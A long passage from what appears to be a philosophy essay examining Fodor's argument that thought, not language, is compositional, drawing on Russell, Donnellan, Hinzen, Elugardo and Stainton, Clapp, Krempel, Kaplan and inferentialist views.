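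This defence works better for the martini than for the book. The guest at the party has made a mistake, so it is natural to say that her words don't quite fit what she means. But Anna has made no mistake. The novel is a book and it is on the table, so her remark seems true, not a falsehood from which Ben can work out a truth. In a thesis on the distinction, Al Khalfa (2020) separates misdescription from the question of whether descriptions have two kinds of linguistic content, and says that early writers concentrated on misdescription. Fodor's example raises the question about content. Kripke himself thought that Russell's theory probably fails because of "improper" descriptions such as "the table", which don't contain enough to single anything out, and Fodor's example contains two such descriptions.

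Later philosophers, including Marga Reimer and Michael Devitt, have argued that "the" does have a referring meaning. People use "the book" for a particular book so regularly that this looks like a convention of English rather than something each hearer has to work out. That is plausible for Anna's remark. However, a detective who finds Smith's body may say "The murderer is insane" with nobody in mind. Since the world contains many murderers, "the murderer" is just as incomplete as "the book", but the detective isn't referring to a particular person, so a referring "the" can't supply what is missing. Whatever does supply it might also complete Anna's sentence, which would then give us no reason to add a second meaning.

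### A silent restriction on "book"

The missing element could be a restriction on the noun. Stanley and Szabó defend silent restrictions of this kind for phrases such as "every beer" at a party. If D stands for the things that matter in the conversation, the part of Russell's formula about the book becomes:

∃x [Book(x) ∧ D(x) ∧ ∀z((Book(z) ∧ D(z)) → z = x)]

The formula now requires only one book among the things in D, so the millions of others no longer make Anna's remark false. With a different D, it also works for the detective, since only one person murdered Smith. The restriction can also vary within a sentence, as in "In every hotel room, the book is on the table", where there is a different book for each room. Stanley would take this as evidence of a silent variable, and Recanati and Collins would answer him as they did about the cigarette.

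If every noun had such a variable, we would expect restricted readings that don't seem to exist. Hinzen takes up Hall's objection that phrases with "a" often have no restriction. Suppose Anna and Ben are discussing the books in her kitchen, and she says "My sister has written a book." Nobody would take her to mean that her sister wrote one of the books in the kitchen. A defender can say that the variable sometimes covers everything, but then Ben has to rely on something other than the grammar to work out when it does.

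Fodor can also ask what D is in Anna's case. It could be the things in the kitchen, the things Ben has lent her or the things he came to collect. Each group contains exactly one book, so her remark is true whichever group D is, but its content differs. Treating her sentence as an abbreviation raised the same problem. A silent restriction gives the sentence the part Fodor said it lacked, but nothing determines which of the three groups Anna's thought is about. She may be thinking only about the novel, not about any group of things.

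### Reference from the edge of the phrase

Hinzen thinks all these repairs start from a wrong account of the sentence. He uses Nirmalangshu Mukherji's observation that "The book is on the table" is a good answer to "Which object is on the table?" but a bad answer to "How many books are on the table?" Russell's paraphrase, "There is exactly one book and exactly one table, and the former is on the latter", is a good answer to the second question but a bad answer to the first.

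He adds that two different sentences hardly ever mean quite the same thing. If fifty of a hundred arrows hit a target, "Many arrows didn't hit the target" is true, but "The target wasn't hit by many arrows" is false on its most natural reading. Turning an active sentence into a passive one can therefore change its meaning, and Russell's paraphrase changes the wording much more. It has words and phrases that Anna's sentence lacks, and no known grammatical operation turns one into the other.

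A follower of Russell can accept all this. He offers the formula as a statement of when Anna's sentence is true, not as another English sentence she might have given as an answer. Speakers present the information differently in the two kinds of answer, but the information could still be the same. Hinzen's evidence does raise some difficulty for Fodor, who used Russell's analysis to measure what the words contribute. If the grammar doesn't support that analysis, Anna's thought may differ from the formula without differing from her sentence.

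Hinzen's own account divides a noun phrase into an edge, where words like "the" and "a" go, and an interior, which contains the noun and its description. He draws on the linguist Giuseppe Longobardi, who argued that proper names move from the interior to the edge. Some of the evidence comes from Italian, where the subject of a sentence can be "il mio Gianni" (literally "the my Gianni") or "Gianni mio", but not "mio Gianni". When the article is absent, the name comes before "mio", as if it had taken the article's place.

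| Phrase | Edge | Interior | What speakers can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meat" in "I had meat" | empty | "meat" | talk about some unspecified amount |
| "Gianni" | the name, which has moved there | empty | refer to a particular person |
| "the book" | "the" | "book" | refer to a particular book, or talk about whatever fits |

"The book" has something definite at its edge, as a name does, and a description in its interior, as "meat" does. Hinzen says we should therefore expect people to use it both like a name and as a description, and Donnellan found that they do. Hinzen's account needs no second meaning for "the" and no silent restriction. It also avoids Fodor's objection to treating "the book" as "that book", since "the" and "that" can both go at the edge of a phrase and still differ in meaning.

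This explains well why "the book" can refer to a particular thing, but it isn't enough to establish Hinzen's claim that the grammar of an utterance fully determines what the speaker says. The two uses of "Smith's murderer is insane" can differ in truth when Jones is innocent. If Donnellan is right that their grammar is the same, the grammar allows both uses and doesn't determine which one the speaker is making. To defend his claim, Hinzen would have to find a structural difference between the two uses or show that they express the same proposition. The edge of the phrase also doesn't determine which book Anna means. Ben has to work that out from the situation, just as he would have to work out whom she meant by "he".

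Hinzen can answer Fodor without the stronger claim. Compositionality allows the situation to settle what a part of the sentence stands for. If the structure of "the book" requires a particular book, and the situation determines that it is Ben's novel, then part of the sentence stands for the novel. Premise 3 would lose its main example. Hinzen would only have to stop saying that context plays no role in this.

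Context seems to contribute more when a waiter says "The ham sandwich wants his bill." Many philosophers say his remark has the same truth conditions as "The customer who ordered a ham sandwich wants his bill", and Hall takes this as strong evidence for free enrichment. Hinzen disagrees, arguing that the waiter uses the description only to identify the customer and then discards it. A colleague could answer "Oh, he didn't order a ham sandwich", referring to the same man, so the waiter hasn't necessarily said that the man ordered one. According to Hinzen, context affects only the choice of description.

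The reply about the colleague is convincing, and it matches what Donnellan said about referential uses. However, in a footnote Hinzen says the waiter's claim is about a person identifiable by "having ordered a ham sandwich". Something has to connect the man with the sandwich, and no word in the sentence means *ordered*. The explanation also works only if the phrase refers to a particular man, but the waiter can also say "Every ham sandwich has paid", which refers to nobody in particular. Hinzen could say that in a café "ham sandwich" can apply to customers, but this, like his treatment of "beer", comes close to what Hall means by enrichment.

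### One book, two ways of thinking of it

Suppose "the book" does stand for the novel when Anna uses it. Anna may still think of the novel as the book she sees in front of her, while Ben thinks of it as the book he bought in Lisbon. Following Frege, philosophers call these two modes of presentation of one object. They matter most when someone doesn't realise he is thinking of the same thing twice. If Ben looks through the kitchen door and sees a book whose cover he can't make out, he may be certain that the book he sees is on the table and unsure whether the book he bought is. He isn't irrational, so he must have two thoughts, though both concern the same novel and table. If "the book" contributes only the novel, it can't distinguish the two thoughts.

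Grammar can supply some of this difference. A man who sees himself in a shop mirror without realising who it is may think, "He is about to trip." He will stop only when he thinks, "I am about to trip." Speakers use "this book" for a book they can see and "the book" for one the hearer should be able to identify. Ben, at the kitchen door, could say, "That book is on the table," and wonder whether it is the book he bought.

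But grammar makes only a few distinctions of this sort, and people can think of a book in any number of ways. The structure of "the book" doesn't distinguish the book Ben bought in Lisbon from the book he lent to Anna. Ben needs more words to express the difference, and Hinzen holds that a sentence with more words expresses a different thought.

Hinzen can reply here as he did about the rain. Ben knows that he bought the novel in Lisbon, but that needn't be part of his thought that the book is on the table. If he concludes that something from Lisbon is on the table, he may simply be combining two beliefs. This reply is reasonable, since not everything a person knows about a book can enter into every thought he has about it. It works less well for Fodor's man who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician. He can say "Paderewski is in town" while thinking of the pianist,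 and later say it while thinking of the politician. The words and grammar are the same, but he would draw different conclusions each time. Hinzen says that no sentence in a language of thought would describe a thought better than the words the speaker utters, but a language with two names for Paderewski would seem to do better here.

So sentences leave out something that may differ between two thoughts about the same thing. Fodor doesn't think this is a failure of communication. Anna wants Ben to know where his novel is. "The book" serves that purpose well because it leaves Ben free to think of the novel in his own way, and he will find it as long as he thinks of the right book. If hearers also had to share the speaker's way of thinking of a thing, people would hardly ever understand each other, because two people seldom know a thing in just the same way.

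This makes it harder for Fodor to use the example, because he says that the hearer ends up with the speaker's thought. If people have the same thought whenever they think the same thing of the same objects, then Ben ends up with Anna's thought, but "the book", if it refers to the novel, already provides everything in that thought about the novel. If thoughts differ whenever the way of thinking differs, Anna's sentence leaves something out, but Ben doesn't end up with her thought. It is also less plausible then that the content of her sentence is her thought, as premise 1 requires. Suppose Anna's flatmate knows the novel only by its torn cover, and she too tells Ben that the book is on the table. Most people would report that the two women told him the same thing, although on this view their thoughts differ.

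Fodor could say that the way of thinking belongs to the mental word rather than to its content. The man's two mental names for Paderewski would then have the same content, just as "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman. This fits Fodor's theory well, but premise 3 is that a sentence can be inexplicit about the *content* of a thought. If ways of thinking aren't part of the content, omitting them doesn't make a sentence inexplicit in that sense.

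### Speaking without a sentence

Ben arrives in a new shirt and Anna says "Nice shirt!" The phrase has no subject or verb, but Ben understands that she thinks his shirt is nice. If a speaker can assert a complete proposition with two words, most of the proposition is missing from the phrase, so there is no need to look for missing parts in complete sentences to show that a thought can contain more than the words that express it.

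One answer is that Anna has shortened a sentence such as "That is a nice shirt". In their introduction to *Ellipsis and Nonsentential Speech*, Elugardo and Stainton (2005) attribute this view to Stanley and to the linguist Jason Merchant. On this view, the grammar supplies a full sentence, which may contain either ordinary words that the speaker doesn't pronounce or special silent elements that get their meaning from words nearby.

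Elugardo and Stainton think that people can assert things with a bare phrase. In their example, Corinne lifts a letter and says "From Spain", and so says of the letter that it is from Spain. This is more than an implicature. If a man holds up a pen and says "Purchased in Germany", he can't sensibly add that he didn't mean the pen was purchased there, and if he knew that it came from Japan, he lied.

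Elugardo and Stainton test the two views by comparing when people can use each kind of expression. Someone who sees Mary in a beautiful dress can say "Nice dress!" without any previous conversation. "Mary's is too" sounds odd in the same situation, although the dress is just as easy to see. The hearer needs earlier words, such as "Anna's dress is nice", to recover the missing part. If "Nice dress!" were a shortened sentence of the same kind, it should need them too. Stanley and Merchant point out exceptions to this rule. For example, one can say "You shouldn't!" to a friend reaching for a third slice of cake, with nothing said before. But these exceptions require a special setting, whereas bare phrases are easy to use whenever people can see what the speaker is talking about.

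The same phrases occur where nobody asserts anything. "Ripe bananas" on a shopping list doesn't state that some bananas are ripe. English grammar must therefore be able to produce the phrase by itself, and the simplest account would be that a speaker pointing at some fruit uses the same phrase. Anyone who thinks the speaker has shortened a sentence must say that the two phrases only sound alike. Elugardo and Stainton also mention people whose aphasia, a language disorder, gives them particular trouble with tense and agreement. If fragments were shortened sentences, these people should find them as hard as full sentences, but they seem to have little trouble with fragments.

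Peter Ludlow offers evidence for the other side. He observes that someone holding up presents can say "From myself". The word "myself" normally requires "I" earlier in the sentence, as in "I got those presents from myself", so he concludes that the fragment contains a silent "I". However, "myself" can also refer to the speaker without an earlier "I", as in "Writers like myself are seldom rich". "From himself" would be a better test, because "himself" can't just refer to whoever is speaking.

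In Korean, a speaker can answer an unspoken question about who bought a book by saying "Yongsu-ka", where the ending "-ka" marks Yongsu as the subject. This suggests that the answer contains an unspoken verb for him to be the subject of. Ellen Barton and Ljiljana Progovac reply that grammar builds phrases from the bottom up, starting with single words, and can stop before it reaches a sentence. They propose a special principle that allows the ending to occur without a verb. Their account is consistent, but the ending is easier to explain if the verb is there.

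Mary Dalrymple questions the contrast because she thinks that even standard ellipsis involves no silent words. In "John saw the flying saucer, and Bill did too", the hearer looks for a property P such that P(John) means that John saw the flying saucer. This is the property of having seen the flying saucer, and the hearer applies it to Bill. If she is right, "Bill did too" has no part, even a silent one, that means *saw the flying saucer*. Ellipsis would then be a case in which the sentence lacks part of the thought, although the hearer would still find the missing part in earlier words rather than in the surroundings.

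If Elugardo and Stainton are right about Corinne, Fodor has a clear case of a thought with a part that the speaker's words lack. Her thought is about the letter, which she supplies by holding it up, and nothing in "from Spain" stands for it. But the case doesn't show that English isn't compositional, because the meanings of "from" and "Spain" fully determine the meaning of "from Spain", which is the property of being from Spain. Premise 1 doesn't hold for fragments, because the meaning of the phrase isn't the whole thought that she uses it to express.

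Tim Kenyon doubts that speakers always assert a definite proposition with a fragment. Anna might have meant that Ben's shirt is nice, that he is wearing a nice shirt or that *that* is a nice shirt, and there may be no fact about which she meant. Kenyon thinks that fragments are more like implicatures in this respect. Stanley similarly says that speakers who use some fragments don't perform genuine speech acts, because what they mean isn't determinate enough to have truth conditions. Lenny Clapp objects that ordinary full sentences are often just as indefinite, so Stanley's standard would exclude much of what people say. It might exclude Anna's "The book is on the table", since she can't tell us which longer description she had in mind.

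Hinzen agrees with Elugardo and Stainton that "Nice shirt!" is not a shortened sentence, but he denies that Anna asserts anything with it. The phrase has no tense, and English doesn't allow "I believe that nice shirt", though it allows "I believe that you are wearing a nice shirt". He says Anna is complimenting Ben, and that "I find this a nice shirt" might offend him because she would only be reporting how she happens to feel. Hinzen accepts that a compliment has to describe the person in a way that could be true, and he calls the phrase a hybrid. On his view, the phrase lacks the grammar of a full proposition because it doesn't express one.

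This is a good account of compliments, but the test with "I believe that" shows only that the phrase isn't a full clause. Elugardo and Stainton already accept that, and they claim that people can assert things without one. "From Spain" isn't a compliment, and Corinne would be lying if she said it knowing the letter was from France. Hinzen concedes in a footnote that other fragments don't express appreciation, and says it isn't clear which proposition they are equivalent to. But Corinne can lie even if several slightly different sentences would report her lie equally well. Hinzen could say instead that "From Spain" is a shortened sentence with a silent subject and tense. He would then need independent grammatical evidence for those silent elements, as he demanded of Stanley for the place in "It is raining".

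## Whether thought is more explicit than language, and what follows

Suppose Fodor is right about the book on the table, and Anna's thought contains something that her sentence leaves out. To conclude that meaning belongs first to thought, he has to show that thoughts don't have gaps of the same kind, and that this difference gives thought priority over language. Clapp argues that if sentences have such gaps, thoughts do too. Krempel argues that Fodor assumes the priority of thought in arguing for it.

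### Clapp's objection to the mixed view

In "Is Even Thought Compositional?" (2012), Clapp examines the view that thought is compositional and language isn't. He assumes for the sake of argument that words and grammar often fail to determine what a speaker says, as Recanati, Carston and Fodor believe. He asks whether anyone has a good argument that thought is different.

The answer depends on what compositionality requires. Krempel explains that Clapp takes the content of a sentence or a thought to be the proposition it expresses, and a proposition to be a set of conditions under which something is true. In the notation of Montague's formula, let F be a way of arranging the concepts c₁ to cₖ into a thought. Thought is then truth-conditionally compositional if for every such F there is a function G such that

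truth conditions of F(c₁, …, cₖ) = G(m(c₁), …, m(cₖ)).

If thought is compositional in Clapp's sense, two thoughts that arrange concepts with the same meanings in the same way must be true under the same conditions. A single pair of such thoughts with different truth conditions would show that thought isn't compositional in this sense.

Clapp finds three arguments for the mixed view inadequate, including Fodor's appeals to the productivity, systematicity and explicitness of thought. Productivity and systematicity were Fodor's standard reasons for thinking that thought is compositional. But English seems to be productive and systematic too, and on the mixed view it isn't compositional. If a language can have both features without being compositional, the fact that thought has them doesn't show that thought is compositional.

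Clapp also denies that thought is systematic with respect to truth conditions. Perry's Z-landers, who have no concept of the place they live in, can illustrate how this might be true. When a Z-lander believes that it is raining, his belief is true only if it is raining in Z-land, so Z-land enters into its truth conditions. If he could recombine everything that enters into the truth conditions of his beliefs, he could also think that Z-land is large. But he can't, because he has no concept of Z-land.

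Fodor argued that a thought can't be inexplicit about its own content. Clapp replies that some thoughts probably don't represent everything in the propositions they express. If so, the concepts in such a thought and their arrangement don't determine when it is true, and thought fails the test for compositionality for the same reason language did. He concludes that the mixed view is unstable, and that anyone who accepts these arguments against the compositionality of language should also give up the compositionality of thought. His conclusion doesn't threaten Stanley's view, since Stanley never accepted the arguments about language.

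### Whether a thought "just is its content"

Fodor's claim that a thought just is its content is a truism if "thought" means what a person thinks. Philosophers often follow Frege in using the word this way, so that Anna and Ben share a thought if they both think that whales are mammals. In this sense a thought is a content, and it contains neither more nor less than itself. But the same is true of the content of a sentence. Fodor complained that the words and structure of sentences don't match their content. To show that thoughts do better, he has to compare mental representations with their content, and on his theory the two are distinct.

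In *The Language of Thought*, Crane (1990) describes a believer as having a mental sentence with a certain content "written" in her head. That sentence is distinct from its content. Fodor himself presupposed this distinction in 2001, when he claimed that a mental representation is automatically compositional relative to whatever content the right semantic theory gives it.

Fodor also needs the distinction for other purposes. In the interview with Jönsson and Brinck, he defended the view that the meaning of a concept is what it refers to. But the concepts *water* and *H₂O* refer to the same stuff, although a person can have one without the other. Fodor answered that the two concepts differ in structure, because nobody can have the concept *H₂O* without the concept *hydrogen*. This is a good answer, but it implies that a child who thinks there is water in the glass and a chemist who thinks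 there is H₂O in it have representations with the same referential content, although only the chemist's has a part for hydrogen. If each thought were identical with its content, the child and the chemist would be having the same thought.

Perry's point about unrepresented places is more damaging, because it applies to Fodor's own example of the clock. According to Fodor, someone who says "It's three o'clock" has a thought about the time here and now. Imagine a villager near Bristol in 1750 who reads three o'clock off a sundial. People then set their clocks by the local sun, and noon came about ten minutes later in Bristol than in London. The villager has never heard that different towns keep different times, so he has had no reason to specify a place when he thinks about the time. His thought looks like this:

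- Mental representation: *it is three o'clock*, with no concept of a place.
- What makes it true: its being three o'clock by the sun in his village.

Suppose that at the same moment a Londoner, misled by a slow watch, also thinks that it is three o'clock. He is wrong, because in London it is ten past. The two men combine the same concepts in the same way at the same time, but the villager's thought is true and the Londoner's is false. Clapp's definition rules out such a pair, so the villager's thought is inexplicit about its truth conditions in the same sense in which Fodor says that people's words are.

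Fodor could insist that each man's thought contains the concept *here*. Perhaps it does, but he would need evidence for this besides the fact that the thought has the wrong truth conditions without it. He complained that semanticists put hidden elements into English sentences merely to keep English compositional, and the same complaint would apply to him if he added *here* to the villager's thought merely to keep thought compositional.

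### What Fodor can reply

Krempel thinks that Clapp's criticism doesn't apply to Fodor because the two mean different things by content. Clapp compares a thought with a proposition that specifies its truth conditions. On her reading, Fodor doesn't say that thoughts get their content from propositions, or that this content consists of truth conditions. The meaning of the villager's thought might not depend on where he is, even if its truth conditions do. Clapp admits that thought could have some other form of content that is compositional.

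Other remarks by Fodor make this defence harder to accept. When Jönsson and Brinck asked what makes a mental representation like a language, he said that it must have reference and, "roughly speaking", truth, and that it must therefore have composition. He also thought that reference was probably the only kind of meaning that composes. If thoughts are compositional because they refer and can be true, it is hard to set aside their truth conditions.

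The same defence would work for English sentences. If the villager's thought has a complete content that doesn't include his village, "It is raining" could have a complete content that doesn't include London. Fodor then couldn't use the sentence to show that language isn't compositional. To distinguish the two cases, he would have to say that the Londoner, unlike the villager, has a concept of the place in mind. This may well be true sometimes, but it is a claim about particular thinkers and doesn't follow from the nature of thought.

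Fodor has a better reply, based on what mental representations do. On his theory, reasoning is a causal process that depends on the form of mental sentences. Anna can leave part of her thought out of her sentence because Ben is intelligent and can work out the rest. But no intelligent reader inside Anna's head interprets her mental sentences for her. If some process in her mind added what was missing, it would have to produce a fuller representation, and she would then reason with that one. So the differences between thoughts that matter to her reasoning must be in the representations themselves.

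The same reply explains why, as Krempel notes, people often assume that thought is unambiguous and that a speaker's thought determines which meaning an ambiguous word has. When Ben says he is going to the bank, Anna may wonder whether he means to fish or to pay in a cheque, but Ben himself is unlikely to wonder.

This is a strong reply, and it makes it plausible that thoughts are usually more explicit than the sentences people use to express them. But it doesn't show that thoughts are fully explicit. It requires a thought to represent only the differences that the thinker has to keep track of, and the villager doesn't have to keep track of where he is to know when to go home. His location determines which local time he is thinking about, even if he doesn't represent the place. If he moved to London and began to plan journeys by coach, he would need to distinguish London time from Bristol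 time, and he would presumably start to represent the place.

Fodor's argument requires more than a difference of degree between thought and language. He denies that English is compositional because some of its sentences contain nothing that corresponds to part of what they express. If he holds thought to the same standard, the villager's thought shows that thought isn't compositional either. He could relax the standard and count a system as compositional if it represents most of what its users need to distinguish. Thought would then qualify, but he would have to explain why English doesn't.

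Thought could be completely explicit without being compositional. Imagine a mind with a stock of mental flags, each standing for a whole state of affairs, as the diver's flag does. If neither the flags nor the states of affairs had parts, nothing in the content would be missing from the flag, but nobody could work out the meaning of one flag from the meanings of others. Krempel points out that explicitness requires only that the structure of a thought not differ from the structure of its content, so it is compatible with thoughts that have no parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who debate whether thought is compositional usually disagree about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents at all.

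### Fodor's earlier argument from language

If explicitness doesn't show that thoughts have constituents, Fodor has to rely on productivity and systematicity instead. He used to argue from these by comparing thought with language. According to *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought*, he argued in 1987 that language is systematic because sentences have constituent structure, so if thoughts are systematic in the same way, they must have constituent structure too.

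Krempel objects that this argument starts from an explanation Fodor withdrew in 2001, that English is systematic because it is compositional. If compositionality doesn't make English systematic, it is unclear why it should make thought systematic. Fodor also loses part of his reason for speaking of a *language* of thought, since the main resemblance between thought and English was supposed to be that both are compositional. Krempel says that the explicitness of thought at most removes an obstacle to thinking that thought is compositional, and gives no positive reason to think so. She concludes only that Fodor needs a new argument that thought is compositional, not that it isn't.

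Jönsson raised the same difficulty in the interview, asking Fodor why the systematicity of thought shows that thought is compositional when the systematicity of language doesn't show that language is. Fodor answered that we can see how language could inherit its systematicity from thought, but that thought couldn't inherit its systematicity from language. He added that it isn't obvious that we need parallel theories of the two.

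This suggests a way to repair the argument. The systematicity of English could be evidence of compositional structure in whatever explains it, which could be thought. The repaired argument doesn't require English to be compositional, so it avoids the conflict with what Fodor said in 2001.

But it does need Fodor's claim that thought couldn't inherit its systematicity from language, which he asserts without argument in the interview. Someone who believes that children learn to think complex thoughts by learning to speak will disagree. Evidence of systematic thinking in creatures without language would count against that view. Fodor said that there is no reason to deny that animals think, and that a language of thought is first of all for thinking with, whether or not its owner can talk. He called it "an issue of fact" whether any animal's abilities require such a system. Research on animals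 and infants could therefore support the priority of thought in a way that the gaps in English sentences can't.

### The charge of circularity

Krempel's most serious objection is that the 2001 argument is circular. Fodor wants compositionality to serve as a neutral test of whether thought or language has underived content. She argues that he can't apply the test without already knowing the result. His reasoning about language goes like this:

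1. The content of a sentence is the thought it expresses.
2. The sentence often lacks a part that the thought has, so language isn't compositional.
3. Therefore language gets its content from thought.

According to Krempel, step 1 already assumes that sentences have no content of their own. She finds the same fault in his reasoning about thought:

1. A thought doesn't get its content from anything else, so it can't fail to match its content.
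2. Thought is therefore explicit and compositional.
3. Therefore thought has underived content.

The argument here is clearly circular, because step 1 already contains what step 3 is supposed to establish. The only reason Fodor gives for thinking that a thought can't be inexplicit is that a thought just is its content, and a philosopher who believes that thoughts get their content from language would reject this from the start.

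The charge is less conclusive against Fodor's reasoning about language. Saying that a sentence and a thought have the same content doesn't settle which gets it from the other. If Anna and Ben own the same car, it doesn't follow that Anna got it from Ben. A philosopher who puts language first could accept that "Whales are mammals" and the belief that whales are mammals have the same content, and still explain the belief in terms of the sentence.

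She would disagree with Fodor about cases where a sentence doesn't match the thought it expresses. He refuses to say that their contents differ, and concludes that the sentence isn't compositional. She would find it natural to say that Anna's sentence means just what its words and grammar determine, and that Anna had something more in mind. Fodor rules this out by using the thought as the standard for judging the sentence. No one who doubted his conclusion would grant that standard, though using it doesn't quite assume the conclusion.

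Fodor might try to do without his reasoning about thought and argue by elimination: one of the two has underived content, and language doesn't, so thought must. Clapp's objection then becomes important, because the following four claims can't all be true:

- Either thought or language has underived content.
- Whatever has underived content is compositional.
- Language is not compositional.
- Thought is not compositional.

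Fodor accepts all but the last. If Clapp is right that the usual reasons for the claim about language support the claim about thought equally well, Fodor has to give up one of the others. The claim that underived content must be compositional looks the weakest, at least if one missing constituent is enough to violate it. Fodor defended it by saying that only compositionality could explain why people can think and say endlessly many new things. But villagers in 1750 could think new thoughts about the time whether or not those thoughts represented the village.

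### Compositionality by degrees

Krempel thinks the partial compositionality she attributes to language would be enough to explain why English is productive and systematic, and that this would restore the comparison Fodor's earlier arguments relied on. Jesse Prinz makes a similar proposal about concepts. He thinks many concepts are prototypes, roughly representations of typical examples, and critics object that prototypes don't combine compositionally. As Krempel reports, he answers that people only need to be *able* to combine concepts compositionally, even if they don't always do so.

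Other arguments that language is compositional don't depend on comparing it with thought. Krempel mentions Peter Pagin's argument that a compositional semantics would reduce the computation a hearer has to do, which would help explain why communication is usually quick and successful. Guillermo Del Pinal argues for compositionality from the way people acquire language.

If both thought and language are compositional to some degree, we can't use compositionality to decide which comes first. Fodor could answer that only a strictly compositional system can have underived content. Krempel replies that Fodor would then have to show that thought is strictly compositional and language isn't, without assuming that the content of a sentence is a thought or that a thought just is its content.

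It isn't obvious what a degree of compositionality is, but one way to understand it is to think of a sentence as limiting the set of thoughts that speakers can literally express with it. Speakers can use "It's three o'clock" to express the thought that it is three in the afternoon in Paris or the thought that it is three in the morning in Chicago, but not any thought to the effect that it is four. The situation then determines which thought in the set the speaker has in mind.

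Words and grammar may determine this set completely, even though they don't determine which member the speaker means. In that case, language is only partly compositional with respect to what a speaker says on an occasion, but fully compositional with respect to what she *can* say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* allows for this in noting that there may be several legitimate conceptions of meaning, and that natural languages may be compositional on some but not others. Anyone making an argument like Fodor's therefore has to specify which kind of meaning it concerns.

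### Kaplan's distinction

The American philosopher David Kaplan drew a distinction that makes this more precise. He separated the *character* of an expression, which is its fixed meaning, from its *content*, which is what that meaning yields in a particular context. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is Anna when Anna uses it and Ben when Ben does. Character can therefore be treated as a function that takes a context and returns a content. Suppose that Anna in London and Ben in Paris both say "I am here" at the same moment:

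| Expression | Fixed meaning | Content when Anna speaks | Content when Ben speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | whoever is speaking | Anna | Ben |
| "am" | is located, at the time of speaking | is located, at that moment | is located, at that moment |
| "here" | the place of speaking | London | Paris |
| "I am here" | the speaker is at the place of speaking at the time of speaking | Anna is in London at that moment | Ben is in Paris at that moment |

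The sentence can be compositional at both levels. If we write char(*e*) for the character of an expression and cont(*e*, *c*) for its content in a context *c*, this means that for each grammatical rule F there are functions G and H such that

char(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(char(e₁), …, char(eₖ))

cont(F(e₁, …, eₖ), *c*) = H(cont(e₁, *c*), …, cont(eₖ, *c*)).

Context supplies Anna and London, each as the content of a word, and adds nothing else. The two levels also differ in what a hearer needs to know. Someone who hears a stranger say "I am here" on a bad telephone line knows from the fixed meaning that what she says is true, but he doesn't know who is where.

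The philosopher Zoltán Szabó uses the distinction to argue that productivity and systematicity support only the compositionality of character, because competent speakers can't in general tell what a new sentence says just by knowing the language. Krempel doubts this. If Ben hears "She left him there" for the first time and can see which people and place the speaker means, he can combine the contents of the words to work out what the speaker has said. A natural explanation is that content is compositional too.

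Kaplan's distinction therefore answers any argument that English can't be compositional simply because what people say depends on the context. It also answers part of Fodor's clock example. The present tense in "It's three o'clock" can refer to the moment of speaking, as the "am" in "I am here" does. Anna's remark is then about one moment if she says it at 3 p.m. and another if she says it at 3 a.m. What she says therefore differs, although neither her sentence nor its content has a part that means *afternoon*. Fodor could still maintain that her *thought* has such a part, but he no longer needs it to distinguish the two remarks.

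The place is harder to account for. When it is three in Paris it isn't three in Chicago, but no word in the sentence refers to either city. Kaplan's distinction applies easily if the sentence contains a silent "here" or a silent variable. Otherwise, the sentence has nothing for the context to give a content to.

The same is true of "It is raining". Suppose English had a rule that a weather sentence with no phrase for the place is about the place where it is spoken. (The rule would be too simple, since Ben in Paris can say "It's raining" about London.) The fixed meaning of the whole sentence would then depend only on the fixed meanings of its parts and on this rule, so English would be compositional at the level of character. But it would not be compositional at the level of content, because at any given moment "is raining" has the same content in London as in Paris, while the whole sentence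 would have different contents in the two cities. Hinzen thinks that the structure of the sentence brings in the Here of the utterance, so he would need a looser formula in which a structure's contribution can vary with the context.

Whether the distinction helps with "The book is on the table" depends on how "the" works. No rule picks out a particular book from the context the way the rule for "I" picks out the speaker. If "the book" can refer to a particular book, as "he" can refer to a particular man, or if "book" has a silent restriction, the context can supply what Anna's words need, and her sentence can be compositional at both levels. But if Russell's analysis captures everything her words contribute, no part of the sentence is sensitive to which book she means, and the distinction doesn't help.

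Kaplan's distinction between fixed meaning and content can apply to thoughts too. When Anna and Ben each think *I am hungry*, they may well use the same kind of mental word for themselves, but her thought is about her and his is about him. Fodor can therefore answer anyone who says that thought isn't compositional merely because its content varies with the thinker. The distinction doesn't help with the villager, whose thought has no part for the place. It therefore helps with thoughts in exactly the cases where it helps with sentences, and unrepresented places remain a problem for both.

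### An inferentialist alternative

Most participants in this dispute assume that a proposition has a definite structure, which a sentence or a thought either matches or doesn't. In *Inferentialism, expressivism, and unarticulated constituents* (*Mind & Language*, 2026), Turbanti starts from a conflict between this conception of content, which goes back to Frege, and how meaning depends on context. He argues that we can resolve the conflict only by relaxing either the assumption that contents are fully articulated or the assumption that they are complete.

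Inferentialists explain the meaning of a sentence by its role in reasoning. On the normative version, which Turbanti favours, this role depends on what a speaker commits herself to by saying something and what entitles her to say it. When the Londoner says "It is raining", for example, she commits herself to its being wet outside and loses the right to say that it is dry. Turbanti draws on the expressivist strand of this tradition. According to *Logical Expressivism and Logical Relations* (Shapiro 2018), logical expressivists such as Robert Brandom explain words like "if" and "not" by what people do with them in discourse, rather than as descriptions of a special domain of facts. On Brandom's account, "if" lets people state openly an inference they already make in practice.

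Turbanti argues that this approach supports a "dynamic" view of the logical form of contents, on which unarticulated constituents are fairly harmless. Of his two assumptions, this view seems to give up full articulation. It might explain the rain example as follows. The Londoner's remark is complete because her listeners know what follows from it and what would show it to be false. But its logical form need not include London until someone has a reason to distinguish London from other places. If a friend in Paris asks on the telephone whether he should take an umbrella, she can say "No, it's raining in *London*." The phrase makes explicit a limit on what he may infer, which already applied when she first spoke.

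If this is right, London became a constituent when she articulated it, so we don't need to ask whether it was hidden in her sentence or present only in her thought. The proposal also allows for the option Fodor left out, that neither thought nor language gets its content from the other. The inferences a person may draw from the sentence "It is raining" and from the belief that it is raining could both depend on a practice of giving reasons in which she speaks as well as thinks.

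Fodor would not have accepted this. He told Jönsson and Brinck that all theories which explain concepts by a thinker's ability to draw inferences fail because such abilities don't compose. What people infer from a phrase doesn't follow from what they infer from its parts. For example, most people who hear about a beach in winter will infer that it is deserted, though they wouldn't infer this from "beach" or "winter" alone.

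A normative inferentialist can reply that the rules of English don't license the inference about the beach, and that people draw it because of what they know about beaches. She then has to separate the inferences that belong to the meaning of a phrase from those that depend on background knowledge. This will be hard for "It is raining", because a hearer can infer that the streets of London are wet only if he knows which city the speaker is talking about.

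## Whether thoughts could be sentences of an inner language

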